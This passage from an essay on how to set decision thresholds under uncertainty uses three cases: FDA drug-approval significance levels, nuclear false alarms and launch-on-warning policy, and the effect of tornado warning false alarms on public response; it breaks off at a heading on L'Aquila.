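*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version of the study, sets out the method in detail. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the harm of each error using a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States, which rates each condition from 0 for full health to 1 for death. For the harm of rejecting an effective drug, they added the deaths from a disease to the years people lived with its disabilities, weighted by severity, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of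 it. This gave 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For the harm of approving an ineffective drug, they did the same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment in general and got 0.07, which they used for every drug. By these estimates, rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as harmful as approving an ineffective one, while for prostate cancer approving an ineffective drug is slightly more harmful.

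Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted harm during the trial. If the drug is useless, everyone in the treatment group suffers its side effects. If it works, every extra participant delays its approval for all other patients. They assumed that adding 1,000 people to each group would do 4 percent as much harm as rejecting the drug altogether. They also assumed each drug had a 50 percent chance of working, and looked for the trial size and significance level that would minimize expected harm.

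| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

Severity explains most of the differences. The number of patients affects the size of the trial, but above about 200,000 patients it hardly changes the best significance level. Montazerhodjat and Lo worked backwards from a conventional trial with 90 percent power and found that it would be ideal for a disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is lower than for any of the 25 diseases.

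Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs for pancreatic cancer and half of them work. With conventional trials at 90 percent power, regulators would approve 450 good drugs and about 13 useless ones. With the trials that Montazerhodjat and Lo recommend, regulators would approve 494 good drugs and 139 useless ones. That is about three extra useless drugs for each extra good one, which is worth accepting if missing a good drug is ten times as bad as approving a useless one.

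### How firm the 27.9 percent is

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if the chance is 60 percent instead of 50, the best significance level for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9 to 51.2 percent, so a useless drug would pass more often than it failed. They present this as a reason for the FDA to use whatever it already knows about a drug. But if only one drug in ten works, the same formulas give a much stricter level of about 4 percent.

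Montazerhodjat and Lo also overstate the loss from missing an effective drug. They set it equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if every effective drug were a cure, although the drug in their model has only a small effect. The loss should be the part of the burden that the drug would remove. If the drug would remove a tenth of the burden, the best significance level for pancreatic cancer again falls to about 4 percent. With both changes it is about 1.4 percent, stricter than the convention they criticise.

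Montazerhodjat and Lo's figure for side effects is an average over all medical treatment, and a toxic cancer drug could do much more harm. Their figure for the severity of prostate cancer is also an average, over 3.7 million men, most of whom are in no immediate danger. A man whose cancer has spread is closer to a pancreatic cancer patient, so a regulator who used the average would be too strict with drugs meant for him. Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that some of their categories combine distinct diseases, for which they had no separate data.

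So they make a good case for varying the threshold with the disease, but a much weaker case for any particular threshold. They suggest that a board of patients, doctors and others could advise the FDA on how bad each error is, while FDA officials would still make the final decision.

### Victims with names

Those officials also have to think about how each error will look afterwards. If a drug injures people, their doctors can often identify the cause, and journalists and lawyers can find the victims. When a good drug arrives two years late, some patients die of their disease in the meantime, and usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

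Frank Cross quotes testimony that Alexander Schmidt gave as FDA commissioner in the 1970s. Schmidt said he could not find a single case in the agency's history in which a congressional committee had investigated its failure to approve a drug, while hearings to criticise approvals had been too frequent to count. He thought this clearly taught his staff to expect an investigation if they approved a controversial drug and none if they turned it down.

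Schmidt's testimony shows that officials had a personal reason to prefer delay. It doesn't show how many good drugs they delayed, and they may have needed some such pressure to balance the pressure from companies with a drug to sell. The difference in blame is also smaller when patients organise. In 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. In 1992, the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and confirm in a later trial that patients do better. Patients can get the drug sooner, and the regulator can still correct a false approval, provided the company finishes the later trial and the regulator is willing to withdraw a drug that fails it.

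### One trial or two

For decades, the FDA read "substantial evidence" as requiring two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing both is one in 1,600, compared with one in 40 for a single trial. But a second trial also gives an effective drug another chance to fail. If an effective drug has a 90 percent chance of passing each trial, its chance of passing both is 81 percent.

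Isakov and her colleagues call the FDA too lenient on prostate cancer drugs because they compare their result with the 2.5 percent level of a single trial. The two-trial rule lowers that level to about 0.06 percent, which is far stricter than the best level for any of the 25 diseases. By that comparison, the FDA is too strict on all of them, including prostate cancer.

Since 1997 the law has explicitly allowed the FDA to accept one trial with "confirmatory evidence", and the agency has often done so. According to BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, 66 percent of the new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 relied on a single trial. According to Kaplan (2026), *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, the number of studies behind each approval has fallen steadily since 2016, and from 2017 the most common number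 was one.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that they accepted that a second trial reduces false approvals in theory, but argued that regulators now have other evidence, such as how a drug acts in the body. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* adds their estimate that a major trial costs $30 million to $150 million, and their warning that repeating a badly designed trial gives false assurance. They are right about bad design, because the one-in-1,600 figure holds only if the two trials don't share a flaw. But a second trial still protects against luck, and the former industry executive Deva Puranam objected that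 under the new default a lucky result could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

Both officials have since left. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* describes the subsequent draft guidance, open for comment until 22 September 2026. The FDA now treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine route to approval in the draft but does not declare it the default. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong outside evidence, or a "highly persuasive" trial that meets a stricter significance level with evidence from early studies.

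These changes lower the threshold for approval, though by less than the step from one in 1,600 to one in 40, because confirmatory evidence should stop some useless drugs. They matter most outside cancer and rare diseases, because one trial was already common in those two areas. In diabetes, for example, the best level in the working paper is 1.3 percent, between the levels for one trial and for two. The policy consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that the February announcement also shifted power from the agency to the companies. Companies used to have to explain why one trial was enough, but under the proposed default the FDA has to explain why it isn't.

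In another draft from 2026, the FDA explains how companies can use Bayesian statistics for the main analysis of a trial. These methods combine the trial's results with a prior estimate of whether the drug works. Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that the aim is to make some trials faster and cheaper. The change could lower the threshold or raise it, because a drug can pass with weaker results if the prior is favourable but needs stronger ones if it is sceptical. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that companies will also have to do more to check their designs in advance.

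The FDA has not become more lenient everywhere. In February 2026 it refused to review a Moderna flu vaccine because it objected to the vaccine used for comparison. A week later it reversed itself, on condition that Moderna do a further study in older adults after approval. In October the agency announced a new plan for reviewing drugs for rare diseases. An analyst quoted in *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought the plan might make approvals more predictable, but that would not necessarily make them easier to get.

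A lower threshold may also change which drugs companies test. *Towards More Flexible False Positive Control in Phase III Randomized Clinical Trials* (2019) raises this possibility, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) models how trial costs and expected profits affect the quality of approved drugs. If weak candidates are more likely to be approved, companies will find more of them worth testing, and a smaller share of the drugs the FDA sees will work. The best significance level then becomes stricter, so an agency that relaxes its standard because half of all candidates work may find that fewer than half do once companies respond.

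### When the thing withheld saves lives

Page meant his reasonable-doubt rule for products with modest benefits. For a pancreatic cancer drug, under Montazerhodjat and Lo's weighting of the two errors, a false alarm (withholding a drug that works) is about ten times as bad as a miss (approving one that doesn't). The regulator should therefore withhold the drug only if she is more than about 91 percent sure that it is useless, the same certainty a jury needs to convict under Blackstone's ratio.

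Those figures assume that the drug would remove the whole burden of the disease. If it would remove only a tenth, the two errors are about equally bad, and she should approve the drug if it is more likely than not to work. Either way, the possibility of another thalidomide doesn't justify a low threshold for keeping drugs off the market. The argument for guarding mainly against misses weakens as a product's benefit grows, and if a drug could save enough lives, the same reasoning favours approving it.

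## Nuclear attack warnings: when acting on a false alarm is the catastrophe

A regulator who wrongly withholds a good drug can approve it a year later, though too late for some patients, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile. If an officer mistakes a computer fault for a nuclear attack and the president believes him, they could start the war that the warning system exists to deter. No danger is worse to miss than a nuclear attack, so a rule that missing a danger is always worse than a false alarm should hold here if it holds anywhere.

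### Launching before the warheads land

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an apparent attack but before any incoming warheads could destroy them on the ground. It matters most for missiles in silos, because the other side knows where the silos are. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), the United States and Russia still kept hundreds of weapons ready for rapid launch a quarter of a century after the Cold War.

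An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. His military assistant, William Odom, once took a call about a missile supposedly launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* recounts that he wondered how to use the four or five minutes he had left.

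American officers of that period sorted warnings in stages. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences among duty officers from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a "threat assessment conference", which brought in senior commanders. One came from a piece of rocket falling out of orbit, one from a Soviet training launch and two from computer faults. No alarm had ever reached the final stage, which brought in the president.

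### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a mass Soviet strike with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern unmistakably matched an all-out attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles.

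In an account attached to Odom's memorandum *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that officers at other command posts, which received some data directly from the sensors, saw within a minute that something was wrong. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had found no missiles. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the alarm false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

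Meanwhile ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews were put on higher alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes.

Technicians had been testing software on NORAD's computers, and a simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but was refused for lack of funds.

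### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, the duty officer ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, reports that the screen next showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and that twelve minutes after the first warning the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles, then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

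The satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers fit no plausible plan of attack, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks. Officers at all the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. But the threat assessment conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and by then the Pacific Command had sent up its airborne command post.

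NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message to test the lines. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing 46-cent chip had turned some of the zeros into twos. Three days later, while engineers were running the same equipment to find the fault, the false alarm recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had recognised the errors and prevented any irrevocable step. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two judgements are compatible, since a crisis can stop well short of war. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the organisational theorist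 Scott Sagan argued that the same faults could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political confrontation.

The nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig is also less confident in human judgement. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), he reconstructs the timeline and finds no good reason to have convened the threat assessment conference, since everyone already believed the data were false. He thinks the officers followed their checklists because the checklists didn't allow for a malfunctioning machine.

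Sources disagree about which alarm one famous story belongs to. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates this to November 1979, but *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) dates it to June 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit June better.

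### September 1983: five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker south of Moscow that received the data. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were tense.

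Petrov's training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack. He also distrusted the satellites, which had gone into service the previous year before they were fully ready, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). Ground radar showed nothing, although it could not have detected missiles until some minutes after the satellites did. He judged the alarm false without waiting for proof. Drawing on a 1999 interview with Petrov, Sweeney (2022) writes in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that about 23 minutes passed before Petrov could relax. RFE/RL reports that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off cloud tops as a launch.

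Accounts differ on what Petrov did and how much it mattered. In Sweeney's version he did not alert his superiors, while others, including Podvig, say that he called them and reported a false alarm. Podvig adds that the computer passed such alarms up the chain automatically, and that at least three higher command centres would have assessed this one. He also argues that Soviet forces in 1983 were organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate, not to launch on warning. In his view, the leadership might have issued a preliminary order but would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. The American nuclear strategist Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. Petrov may have prevented a war if Blair is right, but on Podvig's account he was only one of several safeguards.

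Petrov could doubt his warning because it showed only five missiles, and he reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with so few. The simulation that set off the 1979 alarm at NORAD showed just the kind of attack the officers there were trained to expect, so they needed to check the warning against sensors that the simulation had not affected.

### How likely a serious alarm is to be real

Suppose a real attack has a 1 percent chance each year and would certainly set off the alarm, and there is also one serious false alarm a year. Over a century we would expect one real alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1 percent of serious alarms would be real. The 1 percent chance of attack is only a guess, and one false alarm a year is, if anything, low for 1979 and 1980, when there were four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months.

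A crisis changes the result. Suppose the chance of an attack in the coming week is 10 percent. At one false alarm a year, the chance of a false alarm that week is only about 2 percent, so an alarm would probably be real.

A second sensor can help a lot, provided its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The table is based on a hypothetical second sensor that misses 1 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 percent of false alarms.

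| Chance that the attack is real | First alarm alone | Second sensor confirms it | Second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Week of crisis | 84% | 99.8% | 5% |

In an ordinary year, even a confirmed alarm is no more likely to be real than false, but in a crisis the first alarm alone is convincing. Leaders are therefore most likely to act on a false alarm when they are already closest to war. The table may also overstate how much leaders should trust an alarm in a crisis, because both sides are then moving forces and putting them on alert, which creates more chances for sensors to give false readings and for people to misread them.

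### What a launch would achieve

Let *W* be the harm of a nuclear war started by mistake. If the attack is real, launching does not stop the warheads already in flight. It might destroy some weapons that the attacker has held back, but mainly it preserves the power to retaliate. Let *R* be the value of preserving that power. By the threshold formula, a president should launch only if the probability that the attack is real exceeds

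*W* / (*W* + *R*).

The threshold is 91 percent if *R* is a tenth of *W*, and 99 percent if it is a hundredth. A lone alarm in an ordinary year would justify a launch only if saving the missiles were worth 100 times as much as avoiding an accidental nuclear war. Probably no one would defend that figure. Some people would put *R* at zero or below, because retaliation would kill millions of people in the attacking country after deterrence had already failed.

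If the harm of a miss included the whole harm of a Soviet attack, and that harm were equal to *W*, the president should instead launch whenever an attack was more likely than not, as it is after a lone alarm in the week of crisis. But most of that harm would happen whether or not she launched, so it doesn't belong in the formula. Shrader-Frechette's rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case doesn't determine whether to launch, since launching and waiting can both end in nuclear war.

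### Deterrence and the submarines

Defenders of launch on warning can reply that its main benefit comes before any alarm, because the policy could make a real attack less likely. An enemy may be tempted to strike first if it believes it could destroy a country's missiles in their silos, but it has less to gain if it expects the silos to be empty by the time its warheads land. A calculation that begins with the alarm leaves out this benefit.

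To allow for this, we can compare whole policies. Launch on warning lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack but raises the yearly chance of a mistaken war. If the two wars would be equally bad, the policy is worth having only if it lowers the first chance by more than it raises the second. Suppose there is one serious false alarm a year and one in a thousand leads to a launch. The policy then has to cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than 0.1 percentage points, say from 1 percent to below 0.9 percent. That isn't an absurd hope, so the deterrence argument deserves an answer.

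The usual answer is that submarines already deter an attack. They are hard to find at sea, so an attacker that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation. Launching the land-based missiles early therefore adds little to deterrence but still risks starting a war by mistake.

This reply assumes that someone can still send the submarines their orders. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles fired from Soviet submarines could destroy many of the ground-based sensors and command posts, leaving the country dependent on whatever had taken off in time. Governments can address this weakness by making communications harder to destroy. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union adopted a different solution, a system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles.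 Leaders who trusted such a system had less reason to act on an unconfirmed warning, though Blair was uneasy about leaving so much to automation and so few people.

In *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), two retired generals, the American James Cartwright and the Russian Vladimir Dvorkin, concluded that both countries should give up launch on warning. They were worried by the crisis over Ukraine and wanted to relieve the pressure on leaders to "use or lose" their weapons.

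### Estimating the risk of a mistaken war

The one-in-a-thousand figure above was an illustration. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to estimate the danger more carefully. They treated false alarms as random events with a steady average rate, based partly on American records of conferences from 1977 to 1983. They traced the series of mistakes that would have to follow for the United States or Russia to launch in error, and gave each step a range of probabilities.

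Their median estimate was a 0.9 percent chance of such a war each year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. Over fifty years, a steady yearly risk at the bottom of that range would mean about a 1 percent chance of war, compared with 36 percent at the median and 97 percent at the top. The range is wide because no alarm has ever led to a launch, so estimates for the later steps depend on judgement. The absence of such a war is evidence against the top of the range. At 7 percent a year, the two countries would have had only a 7 percent chance of avoiding one during the 37 years the model covers. At 0.9 percent, they would have had a 72 percent chance, so the record doesn't rule out the median.

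If the median were right and all of the risk came from launch on warning, the policy would have to prevent almost one deliberate attack per century to be justified. At the bottom of the range, it would have to prevent only one every 5,000 years. People may therefore disagree about the policy because they estimate this risk differently, and nobody can measure it well.

### Better sensors and more time

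The three researchers also used the model to test two remedies, and both reduced the risk, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where they worked. One was for each country to keep its missile submarines further from the other's shores, giving leaders more time to check an alarm. The other was to lower the alert level part of the time, so that officers would be less inclined to believe an alarm. The institute cautioned that someone should first study how either change would affect the risk of deliberate war.

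Lowering the alert level raises the threshold for acting on a warning, which reduces mistaken launches but makes officers slower to recognise a real attack. Giving officers more time can reduce both errors if they use it to gather evidence. In Petrov's case, a few more minutes would have let the ground radar confirm or contradict the satellites.

Independent sensors also reduce both errors. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radar detects the missile itself, so sunlight on clouds will not trigger false warnings from both. The computers and cables have to be independent too. In June 1980 several command posts received false warnings from the same faulty equipment at NORAD, so agreement between their screens would not have confirmed an attack. NORAD afterwards changed the format of its test message and added a display showing what it was sending to the other posts. Under most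 conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. The GAO told Congress in 1985 that false warnings were still occurring.

### Starting the engines

Hart and Goldwater defended the decision to send the bomber crews to their aircraft on 3 June. If the attack was real, the bombers had only a few minutes to escape, and if it wasn't, the crews could shut down the engines. An alarm with a 1 percent chance of being real can justify sending crews to their aircraft, but it comes nowhere near justifying a launch.

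Page's argument for a low threshold applies when a precaution is mild or reversible, as starting the engines was. When the precaution is itself a catastrophe, its advocates need evidence strong enough to justify the harm.

Even a mild precaution can become dangerous if an opponent is watching. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and raise their own, setting off a chain reaction. One official refused to rule this out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

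## Tornado and earthquake warnings: whether false alarms weaken later warnings

People who get tornado warnings every spring remember how earlier ones turned out, but the threshold formula treats each decision separately. If people learn from false alarms to ignore warnings, the formula understates the harm of a false alarm, and forecasters who follow it will warn too often.

### How the Weather Service keeps score

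The US National Weather Service publishes three figures each year for its tornado warnings. The probability of detection is the share of tornadoes that a warning covered. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings for which no tornado occurred in the warned area while the warning was in force. The lead time is the time between the warning and the tornado.

*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) lists the service's current goals for tornado warnings: to detect at least 72 percent of tornadoes, keep false alarms to 71 percent of warnings or fewer, and give an average of 13 minutes' notice. The service met its false alarm goal in nine of the twelve years the evaluation covers, but consistently missed its detection and notice goals. Because tornadoes are rare, even a competent forecaster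 can have a false alarm rate of 71 percent.

Since October 2007 the service has officially scored each tornado minute by minute, so a twenty-minute tornado with ten minutes under warning counts as half detected. Unwarned minutes count as zero lead time, so the lead time score depends on both how often forecasters warn and how early. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, found the same problem in an older version of the score, which rose for years because forecasters warned of more tornadoes. When they warned before a tornado touched down, they gave about 19 minutes' notice on average, with no clear trend from 1986 to 2011.

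### Better forecasts and changed thresholds

Brooks and Correia found that the share of tornadoes with a warning before touchdown rose from 26 percent in 1986 to 67 percent in 2002 and 70 percent in 2011, then fell to 50 percent by 2016. To distinguish changes in forecasters' skill from changes in their threshold for issuing warnings, they used the same two-curve model as the inspector's test, with one curve for storms that produce tornadoes and another for storms that don't.

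Forecasters became better at distinguishing storms that would produce tornadoes from those that wouldn't in the early 1990s, probably because of a new network of Doppler radars. In the late 1990s they lowered their threshold for issuing warnings and caught many more tornadoes, while the false alarm ratio hardly changed. Their skill improved again in the early 2000s. In 2012 detection, lead time and the false alarm ratio all fell, although skill stayed about the same. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters had raised their threshold, probably in response to calls for fewer false alarms after the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one in Joplin, Missouri. The National Weather Service had also shortened its standard warning from 45 minutes to 30. Forecasters faced no such pressure over severe thunderstorm warnings, and their scores for those barely changed.

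Seven years earlier, the service had been less concerned about false alarms. In 2005, 77 percent of its tornado warnings were false alarms, above its goal of 73 percent, according to the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006). The service explained that catching more tornadoes meant raising more false alarms, and that emergency managers and journalists had called this "tolerable" in return for accuracy and longer notice.

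The model gives a rough idea of what the service gave up in 2012. Brooks and Correia assume that one in ten storms forecasters consider produces a tornado, and they place the curves 1 to 1.35 standard deviations apart. The results below are for 1,000 storms, 100 of them with tornadoes, and a gap of 1.2.

| Threshold | Tornadoes warned in advance | Tornadoes missed | False alarms | False alarm ratio |
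|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower, as before 2012 | 67 | 33 | 201 | 75% |
| Higher, as after 2012 | 50 | 50 | 104 | 67% |

The higher threshold avoids about six false alarms for each extra tornado missed, so it is an improvement only if missing a tornado is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Missing a tornado that can flatten a town seems far worse than that, but detection fell mostly for weak tornadoes, which seldom kill anyone. Brooks and Correia knew of no attempt to estimate the harm from each kind of error, so the service was choosing a threshold without the figures it needed.

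False alarms also take up people's time. Sutter and Erickson (2010), in *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, studied the switch in October 2007 from warning whole counties to warning only the area in a storm's path. They expected the warned area to shrink by 70 to 75 percent. Allowing for the many people who ignore warnings, they estimated that the change might save 66 million hours of sheltering a year, worth $750 million. Brooks and Correia saw little or no change in detection after the switch. Smaller warning areas spared millions of people a false alarm, and forecasters didn't need to raise the threshold for issuing a warning.

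### Whether people stop listening

If false alarms also make people less likely to take shelter next time, the case for the higher threshold is stronger. The most worrying evidence comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), in which Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios. After allowing for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and how much notice people had, they estimated 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

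They had no data on how people responded to the warnings, and places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) surveyed residents about the warnings in their area, their trust in the Weather Service and what they would do in a hypothetical warning. People who thought the system made more errors trusted it less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. Misses also damaged trust, so a service that raises its warning threshold to protect its reputation may gain trust by issuing fewer false alarms but lose it again by missing more tornadoes.

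Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 tornadoes or warnings between 2008 and 2010. They asked what respondents had done, since people don't always do what they say they would. Those in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. By the study's estimates, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18 percent lower odds of taking any action, and 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing.

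The same people had little idea how often their warnings were false. About 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of the counties more than half of warnings were false. After Trainor and colleagues controlled for other differences, the actual false alarm ratio did not predict people's beliefs about it, and those beliefs did not predict whether they acted.

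Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, got different results from four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states. On average, people guessed that 39 percent of warnings were false, but the actual rate in their counties was about 87 percent. Again, people's guesses did not correlate with the actual rates. The actual rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to act. Fifty-eight percent agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, while 38 percent agreed they would second-guess it. Respondents also reported much more relief than anger.

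Neither study of actual behaviour settles the question. Everyone Trainor and colleagues interviewed after the same event had the same county false-alarm ratio, so their 804 interviews contain at most 17 different ratios. Only 11 percent of the households they tried to interview took part, and nearly a third of the respondents were over 65. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, an average respondent's county had received about a dozen warnings in five years, so a single tornado could move its ratio by eight percentage points. Three in ten respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Because the ratios were so noisy and most were already very high, the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

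Their finding about beliefs may also arise because taking shelter affects how many false alarms people remember. Someone who carries her children to the basement at every warning will remember each unnecessary trip, while a neighbour who sleeps through the warnings may not know how many there were. People who take shelter more often would then report more false alarms, even if false alarms made them slightly less likely to take shelter.

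PreventionWeb presents a University of Washington experiment as the first evidence that false alarms make people less willing to follow weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against this effect, because lowering the false alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Both could be right if people react to a very unreliable source but don't notice a modest improvement in it.

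More recent work suggests that false alarms do not greatly weaken later tornado warnings. In NPR Illinois' *Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?* (2026), the researcher Joseph Trujillo-Falcón says that people who perceive more false alarms are more likely to shelter, as Lim and colleagues found. He blames warning fatigue more on repetitive, ineffective messages than on their number.

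*Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* reports that people responded least to alerts when they had lived under a state of emergency for a long time. It estimates that 8 to 15 percent of civilian casualties in the later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. False alarms may not be the main reason for the decline, since people in a long war have many reasons to stop going to shelters, including exhaustion. A city with sirens every night is also very different from an American county with two or three tornado warnings a year.

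On this evidence, frequent false alarms may make people somewhat less likely to respond to later warnings, even if they can't say how frequent the false alarms have been. Their beliefs about the false alarm rate don't predict their responses well.

### Adding lost trust to the threshold

Even a small effect can change the threshold a great deal. The following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 in wasted time and failing to warn of a tornado costs *L*. Suppose also that each false alarm lowers the response to the next real warning by one percentage point, after which people go back to responding as before. A false alarm then does additional harm of 0.01 × *L*, because one percent of the benefit of the next real warning is lost. Its total cost is 1 + 0.01 × *L*, and the threshold becomes

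*p* > (1 + 0.01 × *L*) / (1 + 0.01 × *L* + *L*).

| Cost of a miss (*L*) | Threshold, each warning alone | Threshold, counting lost response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The correction is negligible for a mild danger but very large for a severe one, because the worse the danger, the more harm people suffer by ignoring the next warning. In the original formula, the threshold falls towards zero as the possible loss grows. With the correction, it never falls below about 1 percent.

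The one-point loss is a guess, but it lies within the range of the surveys. In a county where nine of the last twelve warnings were false alarms and half the residents shelter while the rest do nothing, Trainor and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenth false alarm would cut sheltering by about two percentage points. Lim and colleagues found no effect, and if they are right, the original formula needs no correction. Ripberger and colleagues found that misses can also damage trust, but this matters less here. If a miss reduced the next response by five points, the loss from a miss would rise only from *L* to 1.05 × *L*, which would barely move the threshold.

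A forecaster who accounts for lost trust is like the hungry animal in Trimmer and colleagues' model, which had to save some of its reserves for later alarms. The correction for lost trust applies only when there will be later warnings and people can still choose to ignore them. Forecasters can also limit the loss of trust without staying silent. The Weather Service issues a "watch" when tornadoes are possible, a "warning" when one is imminent or under way, and an "emergency" for the gravest threats, so forecasters can mention a small chance of danger without telling everyone to take shelter.

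### L'Aquila: the danger of a false reassurance

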